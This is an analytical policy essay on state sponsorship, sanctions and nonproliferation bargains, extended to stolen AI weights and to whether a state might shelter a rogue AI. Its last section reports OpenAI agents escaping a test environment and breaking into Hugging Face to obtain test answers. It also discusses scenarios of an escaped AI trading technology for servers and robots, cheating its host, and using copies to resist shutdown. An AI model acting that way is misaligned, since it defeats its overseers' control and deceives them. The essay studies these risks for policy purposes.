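In February 2011 Libyans rose against Qadhafi. In March the Security Council authorized force to protect civilians, and NATO aircraft bombed Qadhafi's forces until rebels captured and killed him in October. A few days after the bombing began, North Korea's foreign ministry described the 2003 settlement as a trick to disarm Libya before attacking it. In 2018 John Bolton, the US national security adviser, proposed Libya as a model for North Korean disarmament. North Korean officials reacted so angrily that Trump briefly called off his first summit with Kim Jong Un.

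North Korea tested its first bomb in 2006, so Qadhafi's overthrow in 2011 can't have caused its programme. Libya may well not have had a weapon by 2011 even if it had kept going. The settlement covered weapons and terrorism, whereas NATO intervened because of Qadhafi's attacks on Libyans. But a government deciding whether to disarm may care more that the United States and Britain helped to overthrow Qadhafi eight years after he agreed with them to disarm.

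A threat to punish a host unless it gives something up includes a promise to leave it alone if it complies. A host that doesn't believe the promise has no reason to comply. This is the commitment problem, and it applies to offers as well as threats.

Let t be the host's estimate of the chance that the pressure will end once it complies. As before, C is the penalty, L is what the host loses by giving up the guest or programme, and B is the value of the benefits on offer. A host that refuses pays C. A host that complies loses L, then gains B if the promise holds and still pays C if it doesn't. It should comply if

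t(B + C) > L

Suppose C = 20, B = 10 and L = 12. The host complies if it thinks the promise has more than a 40% chance of holding. Doubling the penalty C to 40 lowers that threshold to 24%. A harsher penalty can therefore make up for some distrust, unless its harshness convinces the host that its enemies will never stop punishing it. A host that expects punishment whatever it does (t = 0) will refuse at any level of penalty or reward.

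Weapons make the problem worse, because they may also protect the host. Suppose a broken promise would cost a disarmed government a further D = 30, perhaps because its enemies could then overthrow it. The condition becomes

t(B + C + D) > L + D

and with C back at 20, the trust required rises from 40% to 70%. This may be why Qadhafi gave up the Lockerbie suspects more than four years before he gave up his weapons programmes. Two intelligence agents were no protection against an invasion.

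### Iran after the 2015 agreement

Iran agreed in 2015 to limit uranium enrichment to 3.67%, far below weapons grade, in return for relief from nuclear sanctions. It shipped out nearly all its enriched uranium and took about two thirds of its centrifuges out of service. Sanctions, which had cut Iran's oil exports by roughly half, helped bring about the deal. It also helped that the United States accepted some enrichment, having previously wanted Iran to stop altogether.

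International inspectors repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the agreement's main limits. President Trump nevertheless withdrew from the agreement in May 2018 and restored American sanctions, including secondary sanctions. He objected that important limits would expire and that the agreement didn't cover Iran's missiles or the armed groups it supported. Iran stayed within the limits for about another year, then began to exceed them, and by 2021 was enriching uranium to 60%. An ISSF reviewer of Miller's book saw this as an example of how tempted presidents are to abandon commitments made by the other political party.

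Negotiations resumed in April 2025. Trump's envoy, Steve Witkoff, at one point suggested that Iran might again enrich uranium to 3.67%, but the administration later demanded no enrichment at all, according to PBS's *What to know as Iran and the U.S. weigh holding a second round of talks*. Carnegie Endowment's *The United States and Iran Must Overcome Four Challenges* (2025) reports that Israel attacked Iran with American assistance on 13 June, two days before the sixth round, and that the United States bombed the nuclear facilities at Fordow, Isfahan and Natanz nine days later. It also reports that the UN sanctions lifted by the 2015 agreement came back into force in September.

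Much the same thing happened the next year. American envoys met Iran's foreign minister in Geneva less than 48 hours before the United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026 (Davenport, 2026, *U.S. Negotiators Were Ill-Prepared for Serious Nuclear Talks With Iran*). After a ceasefire in April, the American and Iranian presidents signed a memorandum on 17 June. Each side promised not to attack the other, Iran agreed to at least dilute its enriched uranium under inspection, and the United States agreed to end all its sanctions (Davenport, 2026, *Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges to End War, Restart Nuclear Talks*). They gave themselves 60 days to negotiate a final agreement.

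The immediate relief was much easier to reverse than the promise suggested. Washington licensed Iranian oil sales only until 21 August, and American officials had told reporters that the draft would waive sanctions without permanently ending them (AP, *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war*, 2026). Fighting broke out again within about two weeks. The 60 days ran out in August, and Trump announced a campaign of "Economic Warfare" while keeping up a naval blockade (Davenport, *Trump Threatens Economic Warfare on Iran*, 2026).

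By December 2026, the commitment problem was evident in both governments' statements. Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, wanted an agreement that would rule out another war, and guarantees that Washington was serious before going further (Reuters, *Araqchi says Iran wants diplomacy to end war; Trump says terms unacceptable*, 2026). Trump said on 1 December that Iran had not done what it was supposed to do and that the United States no longer needed an agreement (Xinhua, *Trump says U.S. no longer seeking agreement with Iran*, 2026).

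In June 2025, military strikes did what sanctions never had and destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants that Iran was known to be running. In September 2026 Davenport saw no sign of a concerted effort to rebuild. But Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026) reports that Iran has kept inspectors out of the bombed sites since the strikes, and that its highly enriched uranium, some of it close to weapons grade, remains unaccounted for. Arms Control Association's *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks* (2026) adds that Iran had told the IAEA about another enrichment facility at Isfahan in June 2025, and that Israel attacked on the day inspectors were due to see it. The attacks made the penalty for a weapons programme more believable, but they also made it harder to find out whether Iran had such a programme.

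### The list of state sponsors of terrorism

Washington's main formal penalty for hosting terrorists is its list of state sponsors of terrorism, kept since 1979. Listing a country restricts American aid, arms exports, financial transactions and sales of goods with both civilian and military uses. The United States must also oppose loans to it from bodies such as the World Bank. Banks and investors often avoid even legal business with a listed country. After Washington ended its broader sanctions on Syria in July 2025, the listing alone still deterred them, according to The Straits Times' *US removes Syria from terrorism sponsor list, lifting major investment obstacle* (2026).

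Byman's 2008 paper for Brookings criticizes how Washington manages its list of state sponsors of terrorism. Cuba and North Korea were on it although they had done almost nothing to support terrorism in recent years, while Pakistan, a major sponsor, was not. A country is either on the list or off it, so a host gains nothing by giving up some of the terrorists it shelters or cooperating some of the time, which is all that several governments were likely to do. Byman recommends publicly embarrassing passive sponsors first, then imposing symbolic penalties such as travel bans, and adding economic ones later if necessary. He also wants both sides to understand from the beginning what would get each penalty lifted.

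In principle, a government can leave the list by giving no support to terrorism for six months and promising not to support it in future. Congress then has 45 days to object. Sudan took much longer. It stayed on the list until December 2020, even though the Bush and Obama administrations had both described it as a useful partner against terrorism. By then it had put $335 million into escrow for terrorism claims, according to the Congressional Research Service, and agreed to open relations with Israel.

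| Country | Removed | Government at the time | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq | 1982 | Saddam Hussein | Back on the list in 1990 |
| South Yemen | 1990 | None, as it had merged with North Yemen | |
| Iraq | 2004 | A new government after the American invasion | Still off |
| Libya | 2006 | Qadhafi | Still off |
| North Korea | 2008 | Kim Jong Il | Back on the list in 2017 |
| Cuba | 2015 | Raúl Castro | Back on the list in 2021 |
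| Sudan | 2020 | A transitional government after Omar al-Bashir's fall | Still off |
| Syria | 2026 | The former rebels who overthrew Bashar al-Assad | Still off |

Five countries have been taken off the US list of state sponsors of terrorism and stayed off. Libya's government was the only one of the five removed from the list after its own conduct had put the country there, and rebels backed by NATO overthrew it five years later. This record gives a leader of Cuba, Iran or North Korea, the three countries still listed, little reason to think that changing policy leads to permanent relief. The three relistings may have been justified. For example, Iraq was relisted after it invaded Kuwait. But Cuba's status has mostly changed with the president in Washington.

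Syria's removal took effect on 24 August 2026. Secretary of State Marco Rubio credited the new government's steps to distance the country from terrorism. Its president, Ahmed al-Sharaa, once commanded al-Qaeda's Syrian branch, broke with al-Qaeda in 2016, and now cooperates with Washington against Islamic State. Sources familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that Syria had also agreed to cut its imports of Russian oil drastically. That demand is unrelated to terrorism, and it gives other hosts reason to think that giving up the dangerous actors they shelter might not be enough.

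### When penalties and offers have worked

Threats with little offered in return have worked on governments that had a lot to lose and fairly little to give up. In 2009, tax havens quickly gave in to the G20, which asked them only to sign some treaties. Taiwan and South Korea had to give up their bomb programmes, a larger concession, but they kept American protection, which they valued more. Threats had no visible effect on the Taliban, who had few ties to the countries making them.

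A host with few such ties probably needs an offer as well. Libya's settlement had two features that others could copy. The Lockerbie payments fell due in stages as sanctions ended, so neither side had to trust the other with everything at once. Washington also limited its demands to terrorism and weapons, and didn't require Qadhafi to adopt democracy first. Miller (2019) similarly recommends that governments using nuclear sanctions put nonproliferation ahead of their other disputes, lift some non-nuclear sanctions if necessary, and make relief prompt and meaningful, for instance with export credits and clear rules on what business is legal.

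Offers carry a risk, because a government might start a programme or shelter a gang in order to trade it for concessions. North Korea is a better example of this than Libya. The United States took North Korea off its terrorism list in 2008, and North Korea kept its bombs. Libya fits less well because it had wanted a bomb for some thirty years before trading its programme away.

The regime also wants to be able to take benefits back if the host cheats, which makes it harder to give the host the assurance it wants that it will keep them if it doesn't cheat. The 2015 agreement with Iran addressed only the regime's concern. If any of the other parties complained that Iran was in serious breach, UN sanctions would return automatically unless the Security Council voted to keep them off, and the United States or one of its allies could veto that vote. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure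 in 2025. When the United States left the agreement while Iran was complying, Iran had no comparable protection and could respond only by ceasing to comply as well.

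## Would an outsider state take stolen AI model weights, and could it use them?

Iran took 27 years to get from its first centrifuge designs, in 1987, to about 19,000 machines. A state that obtained the weights of a leading AI model would have a finished product, which it could run once it had enough of the right chips. But those chips may be harder to get than the weights, and an outsider has less reason to buy stolen weights when models nearly as good are free.

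### The regime in December 2026

The regime for advanced AI consists mainly of American export controls on chips and AI companies' security around their own models. No treaty governs who may have the technology.

The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs the controls on chips, loosened them in January 2026 and tightened them in November. It used to presume that it would refuse licences to sell certain advanced chips to China, but in January it began to judge applications case by case under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). November's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to send chips to any data centre that supplies a lot of computing to companies from China or other countries under an American arms embargo. Exporters also now need a licence for most sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand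 and Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk that buyers will pass the chips on.

The November rule also abolished the export-control category for AI model weights, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The government had created that category in a January 2025 rule that it never enforced. The companies that own the weights are therefore mainly responsible for protecting them.

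The outsiders are the states that can't freely buy the chips, chiefly China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. China differs from all of Khan's customers because it has leading laboratories of its own, which publish open-weight models whose weights anyone can download.

### What a stolen model would add

A thief selling a leading model has to compete with those free downloads. Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average since 2023, according to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* (2026). A stolen model is therefore worth only what it adds to an open one (V in the decision rule), and this value shrinks as open models improve. A stolen model could be out of date within a year, whereas a working centrifuge enriches as much uranium in its fifth year as in its first.

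A company that wants a better model than the open ones can train its own on a stronger model's answers, a technique called distillation. Many companies legitimately distill their own models. In February 2026 the American company Anthropic reported that the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with its model, Claude. When Anthropic closed accounts, others replaced them within hours.

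That September, a US government advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the list of accused companies. The agencies consider distillation the core of these companies' strategy and think it has saved them a great deal of time and money. They also think the Chinese government probably knew about it, which would make it at least a passive host.

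OpenAI and Google reported similar distillation campaigns, which is good evidence that these ones happened. It is less certain how much they helped. The agencies say that by mid-2025 DeepSeek had copied from several models, including GPT-5, to train its R1 and V3 models, but OpenAI didn't release GPT-5 until that August, more than six months after R1 came out. Just Security, which favours sanctions on the companies, accepts that outsiders can't easily measure what a company gains from a distillation campaign.

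For most purposes, distillation is safer than theft. Although it breaks a company's terms of use, Just Security found that the companies doing it had faced no meaningful consequences. But it works only on models that outsiders can query, not on those a company still keeps internal.

In *Why Steal Model Weights?*, Banerjee sees more value in stealing unreleased models, for the related reason that they would give the thief early access. If a company had a model that made its AI research five times faster, a country that was behind could steal the model and speed up its own research.

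Banerjee expects the weights to reveal little about how the owner trained the model. An exception would be a model trained on the company's internal documents, because a thief could then ask it about them. A reader doubted that even this would work, since current models don't seem to contain the secrets behind their own training. So the thief might have an excellent model but little idea how to build its successor.

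### How many chips a copy needs

Khan's customers had drawings and parts but lacked the practical skill to make centrifuges run reliably. Running a large model takes much less practical skill, because the software is free and engineers in many countries use it to run open models. An unreleased model might depend on its owner's private software, which would slow a thief down. Getting enough chips is likely to be a bigger problem.

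To run at a useful speed, the whole model normally has to fit in the memory of the chips running it. The minimum for one copy is

chips = parameters × bytes per parameter ÷ memory per chip

rounded up to a whole number. The parameters are the numbers that make up the weights, and a gigabyte (GB) is a billion bytes.

DeepSeek-V3, an open model from December 2024, has 671 billion parameters. DeepSeek published most of them at one byte each, so the model takes up about 671 GB. Nvidia's H100 chip has 80 GB of memory, so holding one copy takes at least nine chips. The Chinese company Huawei planned to ship a chip called the 950DT in late 2026. It has 144 GB of memory, according to Tom's Hardware, so five would be enough.

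The leading American companies don't publish the sizes of their models, so the last row of this table uses an invented one.

| Model | Size of the weights | H100s (80 GB) | 950DTs (144 GB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, one byte per parameter | 671 GB | 9 | 5 |
| DeepSeek-V3, two bytes per parameter | 1,342 GB | 17 | 10 |
| Invented model, 5 trillion parameters at one byte | 5,000 GB | 63 | 35 |

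A working copy needs more than the minimum, because the chips also have to hold the text each user is working on. H100s usually come in servers of eight, so DeepSeek-V3 would take two servers, or 16 chips. One large buyer in Singapore paid an average of about $34,000 a chip. At that price, 16 would cost roughly $540,000. Smugglers may charge up to twice as much, but almost any government could still afford it.

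One copy could serve a hacking unit or a small laboratory, but speeding up a country's AI research would take many more. If each copy can support 50 AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, a government that wants 50,000 agents working at once would need 1,000 copies. Running them would take 16,000 chips, costing about $540 million, and perhaps 20 megawatts of electricity. The figure of 50 is an assumption, and a larger model would need more chips. The agents would also need chips for their experiments, since much AI research involves training new models.

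So a state with few chips could use a stolen model for small jobs, but it couldn't get much of the research benefit that makes an unreleased model valuable.

### China's chips, legal and smuggled

China is the only outsider that clearly has that many chips. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts China's total at the equivalent of about 2.8 million H100s, with a plausible range of 1.8 to 4.8 million.

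| Source of the chips | H100-equivalents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Rented in data centres abroad | 1,026,000 | 36% |
| Made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 32% |
| Bought legally from foreign companies | 460,000 | 16% |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 16% |

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a central estimate that smugglers diverted the equivalent of 660,000 H100s by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. This figure combines two estimates. The first starts from court cases and press investigations, which allege that smugglers diverted the equivalent of almost 300,000 H100s, and adjusts for false allegations and undetected smuggling. The second is based on the number of dealers in China and how much each sells. The range is wide partly because nobody knows what share of the smuggling comes to light. Epoch's central guess is about a quarter, but it considers anything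 from 10% to 80% plausible.

China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Juniewicz (2026), in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, considers this mismatch consistent with large-scale smuggling. Kondi (2026), in *Covert Compute*, also traces restricted chips to Chinese universities.

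Megaspeed, a Singapore company with close ties to China, was the buyer that paid $34,000 a chip. Grunewald (2026), in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, reports that Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025. Nvidia checked in late 2025 and could find only about 86,000. Nvidia later said it had located substantially all of them, and Megaspeed denies smuggling any. Megaspeed also rented chips to Alibaba and other Chinese companies, which was generally legal at the time.

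Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, insisted for years that there was no evidence of smuggling. On 3 December 2026 he told the Senate Banking Committee, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026). He also told the senators that no company could stop smuggling alone, and that he believed Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer that it thought would divert them to China (Huang, *Statement of Jensen Huang*, 2026). He did not say how many chips were missing, the figure that McGuire (2026), in *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, had considered the most important thing to learn from the hearings.

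Even the low estimates far exceed the roughly 500 used centrifuges that Khan's network sold to Iran. Companies also ship huge numbers of chips legally, so an illegal shipment is much harder to spot than a load of centrifuge parts.

The November rule should reduce the amount of computing that Chinese companies can rent abroad, though it leaves room for small users. Morrison Foerster puts the licence threshold at 12 million units of processing performance. An H100 scores about 15,800 on that scale, so a Chinese company could still use the equivalent of roughly 760 H100s in one data centre without a licence, enough to run 47 copies of DeepSeek-V3 at 16 chips each.

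### Russia and the poorer outsiders

Russia is an example of a country with a serious chip shortage. Its supercomputers run on outdated processors and it can't make advanced ones, according to Charter 97's *Санкции оставили Россию без передовых чипов для развития ИИ* (2026), which relays a Reuters report. CNews' *Российский бизнес ищет новые каналы поставок GPU-серверов* (2026) reports that unofficial imports of AI servers have also fallen sharply.

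In October Ukrainian drones struck data centres belonging to the bank Sber and the internet company Yandex. The strikes added to existing shortages of chips and electricity, which The Moscow Times' *Russia’s AI Ambitions Take a Hit With Ukrainian Data Center Strikes* (2026) describes. They probably seriously damaged all three of Yandex's supercomputers. Meduza's *Ukrainian strikes on Yandex’s data centers could set back Russia’s AI development* (2026) reports that replacing the damaged Nvidia chips could take years.

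China could supply chips, but it is short of them too. Sber's chief executive said in May that he hoped to use Chinese chips, and Reuters (2026) noted that the bank would compete for them with ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* forecasts that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. A protector loses little by vetoing sanctions, but supplying chips would leave fewer for its own companies.

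Russia could still run a stolen model on a small scale. Jamestown Foundation's *Kremlin Adapting Western Chips for Military AI* describes a server that a Russian company unveiled in December 2025, designed to hold up to 20 Nvidia H200 chips, which Russia can't legally import. A full server would have about 2,800 GB of memory, enough to hold four copies of DeepSeek-V3's weights.

North Korea's hackers have stolen enough cryptocurrency to pay for 16,000 chips many times over. Getting that many past sanctions and supplying them with steady power would be harder than paying for them, though a few dozen would be much easier to bring in and run.

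### States with chips and a lot to lose

Singapore and Malaysia have large data centres full of advanced chips, but they have far more to lose than Russia or North Korea if caught with a stolen model. Under the November rule, American officials will consider import restrictions, tighter chip controls and a lower export-control status for countries that tolerate evasion. The rule covers chips rather than stolen weights, but a government caught with stolen weights could reasonably expect similar penalties.

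Singapore's government responded that it takes its international reputation seriously and doesn't condone companies using their ties to the country to get around other countries' laws (Ang, 2026, *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*). It is also prosecuting the head of Aperia, a Singapore company that worked with Nvidia, over alleged chip smuggling. He has pleaded not guilty.

These states also have less reason to steal, because they can pay for access to most leading models. But a thief could still use their data centres. Dubai supplied Iran for decades while its government remained an American ally. Similarly, a company in Singapore or Malaysia could rent machines to someone running a stolen model, perhaps without the company or the government knowing.

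### Would the owner recognize its model?

If a thief published a stolen model or sold access to it, the owner could probably identify it. Banerjee suggests that a company could train its model to respond in a particular way to a secret phrase. The company could then enter the phrase into a suspicious model and check for that response.

A general resemblance between the suspect model and the original would be weaker evidence of theft, because a model trained on another's answers may come to resemble it. A government accused of theft could say that its companies had only done this kind of training. That excuse would be much less convincing if the suspect model also responded to a secret phrase that no ordinary user had ever entered into the original.

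None of this helps if a government uses the model in secret, because the owner can't query the model. Intelligence agencies tracked centrifuge programmes partly through the unusual components the programmes needed, but two servers running a stolen model look like any others. The owner might find signs of the break-in, but those wouldn't necessarily show who has the weights now. An informant might reveal that, as Chang Hsien-yi revealed Taiwan's nuclear programme. The chance of exposure (p) is therefore lower for secret use than for public sale, but not zero.

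### Who would steal weights, and who would take them?

Banerjee doubts that selling public access to a stolen model would be profitable. Russia, for example, has too few chips to match OpenAI's prices, and the company whose model was stolen could respond by releasing a better one. Another government might pay more than $100 million for the weights themselves, but open models that are only months behind would hold the price down. A state that published the weights would gain little and would publicize the theft.

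A government's main reason to steal a model would be to use it in private. It could have a leading model before anyone else outside the company that built it, and remove the safeguards that stop the model from helping with weapons or mass surveillance. Banerjee therefore worries more about governments than about criminals or activists, and assumes that the only buyers would be countries racing to build the most advanced AI.

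That last assumption may be wrong. North Korea isn't in that race, but a better model could make its cryptocurrency thefts more profitable. A 2% gain on TRM Labs' $7.4 billion estimate for 2026 would be worth about $150 million, more than the $100 million in Banerjee's example. The gain would be much smaller in a year without a theft as large as the Binance one.

China has the most to gain from an unreleased model because it has the chips to use it widely. But it also has the best substitutes, because its own models are close behind and its companies can distil American ones. The penalty might not deter it much. Grunewald estimates that China has received only about 40,000 H200s since the United States began to allow those sales in December 2025, so losing the sales would do it little harm. Just Security adds that China could retaliate by restricting exports of critical minerals, which might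 make Washington hesitate to impose the penalty.

Under the decision rule, whether a state takes stolen weights depends heavily on the model and how the state would use it. Suppose the weights cost the buyer 1 (M = −1) and the risk of harm to the buyer is also 1 (K = 1). That risk includes hidden behaviour that the owner or the thief may have trained into the model. Iraq couldn't tell whether the man offering Khan's designs was a spy, and a buyer of weights would have a similar worry, because it could quickly check that the model worked but not that it was safe. Let the penalty (C) be 10 for an outsider and 40 for a state with lawful access to chips.

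| Buyer and use | V | Expected penalty (pC) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider, released model, secret use | 2 | 0.2 × 10 = 2 | −2, refuses |
| Outsider, unreleased model, secret use | 8 | 0.2 × 10 = 2 | +4, accepts |
| Outsider, unreleased model, public sale | 8 | 0.8 × 10 = 8 | −2, refuses |
| State with lawful access, unreleased model, secret use | 8 | 0.2 × 40 = 8 | −2, refuses |

The numbers are invented, but they fit the rest of the evidence. The state most likely to take stolen weights is an outsider that wants an unreleased model for its own secret use. Exclusion matters because it keeps the penalty for taking them low, as it did for some of Khan's customers. But the outsider best able to use stolen weights also needs them least, which was not true of Khan's customers.

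### What would settle it

Much of the uncertainty is about V. AI companies could compare their unreleased models with the best open ones on tasks that governments care about, such as hacking and AI research. If the gap were small, few governments would have much reason to risk a theft. Researchers could also test how well distillation substitutes for theft by training two otherwise identical models, one with a rival's answers and one without.

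Counting a state's chips is easier than judging its motives. McGuire wants investigators to work with Nvidia and its customers to establish how many chips went to which data centres. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) discusses ways to check a chip's location, which regulators could use to find missing chips.

Companies could also test whether they would recognize altered copies of their own models. A company could give outside testers a copy to alter and hide among other models, then see whether its staff could pick it out. If the staff usually failed, a thief could sell the model openly with much less risk, and the public sale in the table might become worthwhile.

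## Would a state shelter an AI system that acts without authorization?

No state is publicly known to have sheltered an AI system that acts without authorization, so any answer has to rely on analogy with smugglers, gangs and armed groups, and on working out what the state and the system would each gain. Sourbut (2026) notes in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* that AI agents have already broken into other people's computers and broken out of the environments meant to hold them. A full escape, after which a system might need a host, is still hypothetical.

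In July 2026, OpenAI agents left a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, an online hub for AI models and datasets. *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) explains that they were after the answers to the test. They did not look for a sponsor. A host state would be useful only to a system whose aims took much longer to pursue.

### What the system could offer

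*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) suggests that rogue AIs could make their allies much stronger in return for protection and resources. Carl Shulman, who studies AI risk, described such a deal in more detail on the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2023. An escaped system might approach North Korea, or a great power that had fallen behind in AI, such as China or Russia. It would offer technology the country couldn't get elsewhere in exchange for server farms under its own control and workers to build robots.

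V in the decision rule could be enormous for an outsider state, because the system might steal money, run cyber operations or do weapons research for a government that no lawful supplier will help. Shulman accepts that the host and the system would have trouble trusting each other, but thinks the system could provide some benefits that the host could verify immediately. A government that refused would also have to worry that a rival would accept.

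The podcast's host, Dwarkesh Patel, doubted that any government would be stupid enough to help an AI build robot armies. Shulman replied that the system might be a far better negotiator than any human, and compared it to the Spanish conquerors of the Aztec empire. Most of the people who fought the Aztecs were local allies of the Spanish with their own grievances against the empire. The Spanish later subjugated those allies too. The example supports Shulman's claim that factions accept such deals, but it also gives a government that knows the history a good reason to refuse.

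### Would it need a state, and which one?

An escaped system's offer to a government would face more competition than Shulman's account suggests, because the government could instead run free open models under its own control. A thief selling stolen weights faces the same competition. The government would have little reason to take the risk unless the system were far better than those models, perhaps at weapons research or AI research.

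*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* lists the data centres, networks, power, production facilities and robots that an advanced system would need to operate across the world. Some of these alone could keep it running in one region. A small system wouldn't need a government to provide them, because two servers can run one copy of a large open model and anyone with money can rent two.

A state would be more useful to a system trying to run thousands of copies of itself, because that would require a large data centre. But the governments with the most to gain from sheltering one, such as Russia and North Korea, are short of chips. China has the chips but much less need for help from an outside system.

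A data centre is also harder to protect than a person. Russia can refuse to extradite a hacker, who can also move to avoid attack, but a data centre has to stay in one place. Ukrainian drones have already struck data centres belonging to two Russian companies. The AI system would be safest in a country that others are afraid to attack, which suggests a nuclear-armed state such as North Korea, even though North Korea is short of chips.

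### A technical failure or a political one?

People who study AI risk have argued about whether an AI that escaped from OpenAI and allied with North Korea would be a technical or a political problem. On the technical side, OpenAI presumably didn't want the system to leave, so its methods of control must have failed, and better ones would have prevented the alliance. The alliance would also have been impossible if there were no hostile states to join, but ending all human conflict is probably harder than controlling an AI.

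The political argument starts from the word "misaligned", which people use for an AI whose aims differ from those its makers intended. An AI that shared North Korea's aims would be aligned with North Korea but misaligned with the United States, and North Korea would see an American AI loyal to its own government as just as misaligned. On this view, wars break out because the institutions that keep the peace have failed, and people with very different values can live together peacefully when those institutions work.

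Technical control is the more complete remedy where it works, and political remedies matter once it has failed. If OpenAI had kept control, there would be no escaped system for any state to shelter. A refusal by North Korea would still have left the system outside OpenAI's control and able to try another country.

A host state would have little to fear from an escaped AI system that really shared its aims, but its government would struggle to establish that the system did. The system's own makers had thought they could control it, and its escape would give the host reason to distrust it.

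### Promises that neither side can enforce

A state and an escaped AI could not enforce a deal with each other in court. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) observes that deals between people tend to work when neither side can be sure of winning a fight, and warns that a sufficiently capable AI might upset that balance.

Thompson (2025), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, is more hopeful. Thompson, an economist, models an AI that cares nothing for people and can either trade with them or steal from them. People then decide whether to punish theft, which costs them something too. The model concerns humanity as a whole, but it fits a host and its guest quite well. These payoffs are invented:

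| What happens | The AI gets | The host gets |
|---|---|---|
| The AI keeps the bargain | 5 | 6 |
| The AI cheats and the host does nothing | 12 | −10 |
| The AI cheats and the host shuts it down | −20 | −4 |

If the AI cheats, the host will shut it down, because the host then loses 4 instead of 10. The AI can work this out in advance, so it keeps the bargain and gets 5, without either side having to trust the other.

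Suppose that after a year the host's banks and air defences depend on the system, so the host would lose 15 by shutting it down instead of 4. The host would rather tolerate the cheating and lose 10. The AI can work this out, so it cheats and gets 12. A deal that was safe at first can therefore become unsafe as the host comes to rely on the system, because its threat to shut the system down is no longer credible.

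Thompson also considers an AI too strong to punish. Even that AI cannot steal what people have not yet produced, so they can refuse to produce more than they need to live on unless the AI pays them in advance. A host could do something similar by supplying electricity one month at a time in return for results. In Thompson's model, the worst outcome occurs only if people cannot punish the AI, they have nowhere else to go, and the AI cares only about the short term.

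That conclusion depends on the AI continuing to need what people produce. The deal that Shulman described would end this dependence, because the system would ask for its own robots and server farms. A careful host would refuse and would keep control of the power supply. The system would then get much less from the deal, and the host government could switch it off as soon as it had handed over its best work.

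*How to Count AIs* (2026) suggests giving AI agents a legal form, the "A-corp", through which they could own assets where courts can monitor them. Making lawful activity more rewarding would make going rogue less attractive by comparison. This resembles the exclusion view, except that the outsider is the AI rather than the state hosting it. An AI that can earn and keep resources lawfully has less reason to look for a state that will shelter it. The proposal would give less incentive to a system whose aims no court would permit, since the same law would let the authorities confiscate its assets and shut it down.

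### The danger to the host

Al-Qaeda tried to kill Pakistan's president but was never likely to run the country, whereas a capable AI inside a state's data centres might take control of the systems its government depends on. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* warns that a rogue AI would have different motives from human opponents and might be impossible to deter or threaten. The warning is about the United States, but a host state would have the same difficulty, and the AI would already be inside its borders.

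This makes K the most important term in the decision rule. Suppose the technology is worth 50 to a government, the chance of exposure is 50% and the penalty is 10. Before counting any danger from the system itself, the deal is worth 50 − (0.5 × 10) = 45. A government that values staying in power at 1,000 should accept only if it thinks the system has less than a 4.5% chance of overthrowing it.

A government that already has a 50% chance of falling has less to lose. Being overthrown by the AI system it shelters would mean losing 500 on average rather than 1,000, so it would accept up to a 9% risk of that happening. The deal might also help the government survive, which would raise that limit further. The most likely active host is therefore a government in serious trouble. Byman expects Iran's restraint with its proxies to fail in the same circumstances.

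Leaders might also misjudge the danger. Few have experience with such systems, and some of the advice they received would come from the system itself. The Taliban sheltered bin Laden partly because he was useful, and may not have believed American warnings about him. A government could also disbelieve warnings about an AI that was useful and had so far done everything it promised.

### Seizing the guest or trading it away

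A host that owns the data centre could stop the system, copy its weights and run the copy under guard. It would then have something close to a stolen model, with much of the technology and less of the danger, though the copy might still have the original's aims. Seizing the system would be much safer than allying with it, so a competent government should prefer to seize it if it can.

The host state might instead betray the AI to its enemies, as Carter thinks governments do with armed groups. Washington would presumably offer a lot for the location of an escaped American system, perhaps sanctions relief. Sudan tried to get something for expelling bin Laden and received little immediate credit. A government that gave up an AI might also get less than it hoped, because Washington would know that the government could hand over the machines and keep a copy of the weights.

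Copies in other countries also protect an AI system, because shutting down the host's machines may not stop it from retaliating. The host might leave it alone out of fear, as a government might with an armed group it dares not evict.

Each of these choices gives an AI a reason to avoid dealing with governments. A state capable of housing it well could also seize it, and a weak state may lack both the chips and the power to run it. An AI able to foresee this might prefer to run in a country whose government doesn't know it is there.

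### Hosts that have not noticed

A government that doesn't know such a system is running on its territory is an unwitting host. If it finds out and doesn't remove the system, it becomes a passive or an unwilling host. In all three cases, foreign governments may see only that the system is still running there.

Past havens suggest that an AI is more likely to find an unwitting host than a government willing to bargain with it. Al-Qaeda in Germany, Khan's network in Malaysia and the services that launder stolen cryptocurrency through rented Dutch servers all used ordinary facilities in countries where those facilities work well. Chips are even more concentrated in these countries than good banks or factories are, and a system that uses them without a bargain doesn't have to rely on promises between itself and a government.

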